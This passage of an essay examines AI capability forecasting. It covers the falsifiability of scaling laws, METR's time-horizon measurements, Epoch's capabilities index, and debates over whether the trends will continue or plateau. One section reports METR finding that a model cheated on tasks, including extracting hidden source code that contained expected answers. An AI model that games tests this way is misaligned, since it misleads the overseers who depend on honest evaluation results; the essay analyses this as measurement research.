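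Extrapolating the loss itself is also risky when the experiments are small. Lourie and colleagues fitted the usual loss formula to several separate sets of 128 training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. That variation is another problem for Patel's idea of placing AGI near the irreducible loss.

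### Can the scaling hypothesis be wrong?

People use "the scaling hypothesis" for two claims, which *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) calls weak and strong. The weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law in training compute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

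Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the weak hypothesis is easy to falsify, because the loss could stop falling as compute grows. They also find it uninteresting, since nobody would care much about the loss if it had no connection to what models can do. The strong hypothesis matters, but it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Its supporters can count a new ability in the next model as a success, and if none appears, they can say that a larger model will have one. For example, Wei and colleagues' paper describes tasks that models can't yet do, including dozens in BIG-Bench, as "prime candidates for future emergence", but gives no date or amount of compute for any of them.

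One argument for the strong hypothesis is that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever made this argument when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Patel's Believer agrees. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that there is some evidence for it. For example, a language model trained on the board game Othello builds an internal representation of the board and uses it to choose moves. But we can't tell from this which ability a model will gain next, or at what loss.

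Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's verdict on the weak hypothesis is a little too simple. In experiments on small models by Lourie and colleagues, no scaling law was visible when the researchers tried only 4 training configurations at each size. Sixteen were still too few for a reliable estimate, but with 256 the law was accurate. If someone had stopped at 16 and announced a refutation, a supporter would have been right to blame the tuning. But the weak hypothesis has passed tests that it could have failed, such as the prediction of GPT-4's loss. And if equal loss means equal abilities for models with the same training data, the hypothesis is also more interesting than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin allow.

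The criticism of the strong hypothesis is more convincing. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to predict exactly which abilities will emerge and to preregister their work (record the hypothesis and planned analysis before the experiment). This would answer the criticism for any particular prediction. For example, if a developer predicts that a model with a stated amount of compute will solve 60% of a named test, the result can prove the prediction wrong.

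OpenAI had already done something close to this with HumanEval more than a year before Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's paper came out. Their paper cites the GPT-4 report for its loss curve but doesn't discuss its coding predictions. OpenAI made those predictions for a specific test, using only information from before training, and they failed for one of six groups of problems. OpenAI also said it planned to register predictions for other capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal.

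But the HumanEval prediction supports the claim that models improve predictably at tasks smaller models can already do a little, which is weaker than the strong hypothesis. To test the strong hypothesis, researchers would have to name a task on which current models do no better than chance and predict how much compute a model needs to succeed at it. The backtests don't meet this requirement either, because the larger models already existed when the researchers made their predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a possible way to begin, which is to track the probability a model gives to the correct answer, since this may start to rise long before the model's score does.

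Even correctly predicting a model's test score would not tell us what the test measures. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of IQ tests, on which commentators had credited GPT-4 with a score of 150 and Claude 3 with 100. People's results on different reasoning tests are highly correlated, which suggests that the tests measure the same underlying ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that language models' results lack the necessary correlations, so the models' IQ scores mean very little.

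Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI that can do the whole job of an AI researcher by 2027 is specific enough to be falsifiable. But it doesn't follow from the scaling laws, because none of these studies fitted a curve from loss to the ability to do that job. Sceptics can't safely infer lasting limits from what current models can't do, either. GPT-3's failure on Word in Context looked like a limit of its design until someone trained a larger model that did better.

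## How fast have measured capabilities grown?

The third step in the argument is that measured abilities rise steadily over time. The graphs behind this claim plot ability against release date rather than compute, so they combine the effects of compute, algorithms, data, tools and money.

Forecasters can use a trend in measured capabilities to estimate dates because it tracks progress by year, which a scaling law does not. But nobody can rerun 2025 with half the investment to measure how much of that year's progress came from spending.

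The two best-known trends of this kind come from METR and Epoch AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI models in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR measures it in four steps:

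1. METR collects tasks that a program can score as passed or failed. The current set has 228, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, with the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow person raises less than they would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an estimate.
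3. Each AI attempts each task six to eight times, and METR records the share of attempts that succeed.
4. METR fits a curve to these results and reads off the task length at which the AI's predicted chance of success is 50%.

METR (2026) gives the equation in a note on its modelling assumptions. Slightly rearranged, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. It follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, and METR fits h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that near-duplicates don't dominate the fit.

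Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's first measurements of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, put its time horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two horizons determine the whole curve. At 80%, the term in brackets is a quarter, so 27 minutes = 289 minutes × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.58.

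| Chance of success | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The first and last rows are extrapolations. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the 52 hours can't be checked against data. METR has tasks that take seconds, but far too few to measure a 99% success rate. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The seven seconds therefore come from the shape of the curve, which METR chose partly because it is simple. Even the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement,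 because the curve has only two parameters and better results on very long tasks can lower it.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it can work on its own. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Stringing short problems together doesn't lengthen the horizon, because METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

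### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some leading models on the current set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
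| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake that had modestly inflated the horizons of recent models. The two later values come from later measurements. Even with generous allowances for error, an increase from a few minutes to many hours in three years is very large.

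How fast the horizon doubles depends on where one starts counting. METR (2026) gave three answers when it introduced the current task set.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 therefore expects nearly five times as much growth in the next year as one who starts it in 2019. Progress may well have accelerated, but the choice of tasks also affects the measured rate. On the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. When METR changed the set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The long-run doubling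 time of 196 days didn't change, but it still relies on the old measurements for models from before 2023.

Short windows are also more sensitive to mistakes. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half of METR's estimate, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, calculated from those two models alone, would rise from about 151 to 179 days. Calculated the same way, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 would rise from about 113 to 193 days, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear. METR worries that a consistent error in estimating the length of its longest tasks, most of which have no measured human times, could distort the acceleration in 2025. It is more confident in the long-run slope because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

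### Running out of long tasks

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 20%. It affected earlier language models less, so it also made the recent trend slightly less steep.

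METR then checked other choices that it could reasonably have made. The results for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, show how much these matter near the end of the range:

- METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is better than it really did, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks.
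- Using only tasks that METR had kept private lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- A single person's time on a task can easily be two or three times too long or too short. Allowing for this noise might lower the horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

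Most of these alternatives lower the estimate, so the headline figures for recent models are probably somewhat high. Most of the resulting estimates still fall within METR's interval, which is very wide. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR staff have urged people not to read too much into the latest results.

The bigger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of these. If an AI passes most of the long tasks, its results would look much the same whether its horizon was 16 hours or 60. METR (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated only weeks after introducing it. When METR added Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

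In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts in which it cheated.

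| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these values a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend is a sensible way to judge one model, but it means the model can't also serve as new evidence for the trend.

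In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

*METR introduces a new metric*, an article in The Decoder, describes the expenditure horizon, a measure without a pass mark that METR is trying. It is the budget at which an AI and human experts get the same improvement for the same money. Below it, the AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public project whose volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It put the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and let each AI spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from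 $0 to $3,300. This is much less impressive than a 12-hour time horizon would suggest, but it is only one project, the estimate of what human work costs is very uncertain, and the AIs started from code that volunteers had already improved dozens of times.

### Are equal multiples equal gains?

METR's graph has a logarithmic scale, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the two jumps are equally hard. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that can never fall, and estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs succeeded at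 it.

The average difficulty of tasks for AI rose almost in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but barely rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. A small improvement in this range can therefore greatly lengthen an AI's time horizon, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Their curves predicted results on tasks they had held back better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs, so recent horizons change little.

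Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that the growth since GPT-4 was real. They calculated each AI's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), and both rise steadily. Because METR's straight-line assumption ignores the flat stretch, its graph follows the AIs' ability more closely than it follows their true horizons, and not every value on it is an accurate number of minutes.

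Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither their calculations nor METR's use release dates, so the trend appears only when someone plots the results against time. But they see no reason to expect the trend to continue for longer tasks. If METR builds tasks that take weeks, AIs might advance very quickly through another range of task lengths where difficulty barely rises, or get stuck where it rises steeply.

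A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian think that the construct validity of time horizons depends on five conditions. They assume the first three, which are that the tasks are representative of real ones, that one number for difficulty and one for ability can describe the results, and that human time means the same thing for every task and METR has measured it well. They test only the last two, which are that human time predicts whether AIs succeed and that equal differences in horizon mean the same thing everywhere. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall, but not among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

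### Epoch's index

Epoch AI takes a different approach, which avoids human time altogether. A single benchmark is useful only for a short period, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one long scale. The method works because many models have taken several of the same tests. If a model does well on an easy benchmark and badly on a hard one, it connects the two. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

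score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable than that scores 73% on a benchmark with a = 1 and 95% on one with a = 3. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and a together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both using WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and a scale with larger numbers.

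The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). The formula does not use dates or compute, so it did not force the rise to be steady. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stayed the same, so the trend clearly reflects more than scaling.

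On Epoch's scale, progress is a straight line, while on METR's it is exponential. The two are compatible. Ho and colleagues compared models that appear in both datasets and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with capability (R² = 0.85):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An extra 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which corresponds to a doubling time of about four months. So the exponential trend depends on measuring ability in human time, and it doesn't show that ability itself, if there is such a quantity, grows exponentially.

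Ho and colleagues made what they call a naive forecast. If the linear trend continues, the best model in October 2028 will have a capability of about 4.4, which is three more jumps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because their formula turns 4.4 units into about 1,900 hours. That is 11 weeks of continuous work, which falls inside the interval, but 48 working weeks of 40 hours, which falls outside it. The conversion is also an extrapolation, because it is based on models with horizons of a few hours at most. They warn that slower growth in compute could hold the trend back and that AI's contribution to AI research could speed it up.

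Like METR, they found signs of acceleration. In their best fit, capabilities grew by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterward. But when they tested the method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The two datasets show a similar change around the same time, which is stronger evidence than either alone, although they measure many of the same models.

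More recent evidence depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's study of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR concluded that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Epoch's index shows a clear acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with only public models, one could argue that there was a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

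Any single number also hides differences between skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Ho and colleagues had found similar specialisation in earlier models. Their index predicts most benchmark scores well, but the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and many are unlike real work. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its influence on the index. A rising index is good evidence that models are improving at the kinds of tests people build for them, but weaker evidence of progress on everything else AGI would have to do.

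### From tidy tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Most jobs have few tasks like this. METR also compares AIs with people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code. An experienced employee would often be faster. AIs do worse on METR's messier tasks, and they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

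Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks involve no coordination with other people or AIs, and few have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This matters more for the level of the horizon than for its growth. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because AIs could improve quickly at tidy tasks and slowly at messy ones. There is good reason to expect this, since developers train models on automatically scored problems.

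Time horizons also differ between fields. METR applied its method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. The trends were similarly exponential, which supports the idea that growth carries over between fields better than the horizons themselves. But a time horizon has little meaning when the time a task takes humans doesn't predict whether models succeed, as sometimes happens. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and whether its models succeeded, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. METR found only a weak link between human time and success in video understanding. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues that found the same on a wide range of tasks from the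 labour market.

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November 2026 covers tasks its researchers needed done. Between March and October, the estimated share that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

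A rough calculation puts these results on METR's scale. If success follows METR's formula and the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but the October horizon is only a fifth of METR's lowest value for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 80% horizon rose much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are fragile because the curve fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't test the formula. The 80% horizons are also well below the task lengths OpenAI reported, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks in October.

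In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's graph greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, the length of task its models complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's data support his claim about task length and probably his claim about slower growth in reliable work. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so AI is also improving rapidly outside METR's benchmark. OpenAI's tasks are still AI research, which is close to what METR measures, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at nursing, management or law.

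## Is extrapolating a trend itself speculation?

The fourth step in the argument is that measured abilities will keep rising. Even a perfectly measured trend covers only the past, so someone can accept every number on METR's and Epoch's graphs and still object to extending the lines.

### The case against extending the line

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of this objection in 2024, under the heading "Trend extrapolation is baseless speculation". They argue that no exponential trend can continue forever, and that nobody can tell from a trendline that it is about to level off, especially when the growth stops suddenly. Their examples are processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and aeroplane speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. Manufacturers gave up on faster clocks because they had become expensive and no longer did much for overall performance. Airlines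 came to care more about fuel than speed, and neither decision was visible in the earlier data.

Narayanan and Kapoor think language models could go the same way, because how far to scale is ultimately a business decision. They wrote that a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling might remain, or none. But they also saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. That confident forecast doesn't follow from the unpredictability of trends, because if nobody can tell when a trend will end, it could last long enough to reach AGI. Their confidence comes from a separate view, which they hold more tentatively, that language models may learn only the tasks represented in their training data, in which case more data will eventually stop helping.

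Computers kept getting faster after processor clock speeds levelled off, because chip designers found other ways to do more work per second. So one measure can plateau while the ability people care about keeps improving.

In online debates, some critics go further and argue that extrapolation without a causal explanation isn't empirical, however much data it uses. Their example is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, over 24 times the size of today's world economy. Nobody believes this will happen, because everyone knows something about the economy that the graph doesn't show. These critics want AI forecasters to explain what drives the trend and why it will continue, and they think the trend line adds nothing to that explanation.

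The revenue example works because revenue has a known ceiling. Nobody has found an equivalent ceiling for time horizons, so the example shows that they probably have a limit too, but not whether that limit is near.

### A plateau is a forecast too

Someone who says that progress will level off before AGI is making a forecast, and needs evidence about where the trend will flatten. Saying that nobody knows what comes next is not a forecast, but anyone who says it should also take the possibility of very fast progress seriously.

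The usual model of a plateau is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, a quantity f grows at the rate k(1 − f/L), where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While f is small compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the growth is almost exponential. Early data therefore contain very little information about the ceiling or the turning point, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains.

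Suppose that a time horizon follows a logistic curve and at first doubles every 131 days, which is METR's estimate for models released since 2023. The doubling time rises to 132 days when the horizon reaches 1% of its ceiling, and to about 146 days at 10%. METR's estimates of the doubling time vary far more than this with the starting year, so nobody could detect either change.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that sigmoids often fit past data very well but predict the future poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point, where growth begins to slow. Forecasters who fit sigmoids to incomplete data typically place the inflection point close to the present, and early forecasts of this kind consistently underestimated how large the COVID-19 pandemic would become.

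A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so anyone who says that a quantity on such a curve has passed that point is predicting that it will never double again.

### The sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published in February 2026. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future.

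The two groups got different answers largely because they measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which penalises a curve for being wrong by a large factor. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself, which penalises a curve for being wrong by many minutes. The table shows how much this matters for two imaginary models.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
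|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 4 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Horizon on the curve | 8 minutes | 154 minutes |
| Squared error in minutes | 16 | 196 |
| Squared error in logarithms | 0.48 | 0.009 |

When measured in minutes, a 10% error on the strong model counts 12 times as much as a factor-of-two error on the weak one, but in logarithms the weak model's error counts about 50 times as much as the strong model's.

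The Pennsylvania sigmoid therefore depends almost entirely on the eight models released since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their horizons rose in a roughly straight line when plotted in minutes. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection, so the best fit placed the inflection among these models. METR's method gives more weight to the earlier models, whose horizons had grown exponentially for years.

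Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. Its intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 both extend about a factor of two in each direction, which is a few minutes for GPT-4 and several hours for GPT-5. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors in minutes.

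Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate curve, which treats an AI model's horizon as the product of its base model's ability and the boost from training it to reason. If each follows its own sigmoid, the second can grow quickly as the first levels off, and the product can keep growing rapidly for longer than either part alone. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

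They compared the curves by mean squared error. The last column is the square root of that error, which is roughly how far each curve typically misses.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, each a sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

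These scores are weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues calculated them on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves, so the scores don't measure how well any curve predicts. The single sigmoid also has an unfair advantage, because it is the only curve in the table fitted to minimise this error.

The last row shows that the comparison can be misleading. With the reasoning boost set close to zero, a product of two exponentials can match METR's exponential almost exactly, yet its error is more than eight times as large as METR's. Since the curves can have nearly the same shape, the difference in error must come from how the researchers fitted them.

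Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they aim to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous one of their own. They also admit that their two-part model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely that is. But they write in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, and the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has an even firmer title: *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their results support only the more modest claim that 15 data points can't rule out a plateau.

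### What later models did

The single sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, two months before GPT-5 came out. If it passes close to GPT-5's horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes on the task set that Ge and colleagues used, its ceiling is therefore at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was already slightly above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had results for Claude Opus 4.5 by January 2026, but it wasn't among the 15 models.

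GPT-5 has a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's current tasks, which would raise the ceiling to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, reached 12 hours. Its interval is too wide for this result alone to be conclusive. But an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours a month later, so the single sigmoid failed almost immediately.

The long-run exponential's forecast was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours and doubling every 196 days, it predicted a horizon of about 7 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. The faster doubling time of 131 days gives about 9 hours, and 89 days gives about 15. All of these fall within METR's interval for Opus 4.6, so one new model's result can rule out a curve that has nearly reached its ceiling but can't show which of these growth rates is right.

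The two-part model is harder to judge because it differs clearly from METR's exponential only after July 2026, and METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. It would therefore be hard to tell from METR's graph whether a plateau began this summer.

### Many curves through the same points

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion with better statistics. Its author modelled the AIs' successes and failures on individual tasks and tried four curves for how ability grows over time. One was a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon. Two allowed growth to accelerate, and the last levelled off. All four predicted task results that the author had held back about equally well. The table gives each curve's average date for reaching two horizons at a 50% success rate.

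| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give dates that differ by 10 months for the nearer threshold and by two and a half years for the further one. The choice between them and the fourth curve matters far more, and the data aren't enough to make it. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

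In a reply, a METR staff member pointed out that the analysis left out models from before 2024. The staff member expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve to fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models, but the four curves still scored about the same.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test than Ge and colleagues did, comparing curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues also credit reasoning for the recent growth. They disagree with the optimists mainly about whether reasoning is a single boost that will run out or one of a series, and fitting a curve to past horizons can't resolve that disagreement.

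### Alexander's rule for how long trends last

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to forecasts of this kind in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but says it need not do so at the moment someone analyses it. He gives three examples of plateaus forecast too early. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would flatten out, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency forecast in successive editions of its annual *World Energy Outlook* that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued at about the same rate. The third example is the Pennsylvania sigmoid, and the next model released far exceeded it.

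He is right about that curve, though he presents it as a prediction of the likely future, which is more than its authors claimed. His examples also have a selection problem, because he chose them for the plateau's failure to arrive, just as Narayanan and Kapoor chose theirs because it did. Both sides can use the airspeed record, which Alexander describes as a series of technologies, each taking over when the previous one reached its limit, until nobody was willing to pay for another.

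Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. For trends that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling to 2019, so his median forecast is that it will last another seven years. He puts the chance of the trend ending within two years at 22%.

If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next y years is y/(t + y), assuming we are equally likely to be looking at it at any point in its life. For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. It will end that soon only if at least seven-ninths of its life is already over, and the chance of that is two in nine.

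The result depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the start of METR's fastest trend | 2 years | 50% |

Under this rule, the long-run trend is fairly likely to continue, but the recent, faster trend has only even odds of lasting until 2028. Forecasts of AGI within a few years often rely on the faster trend.

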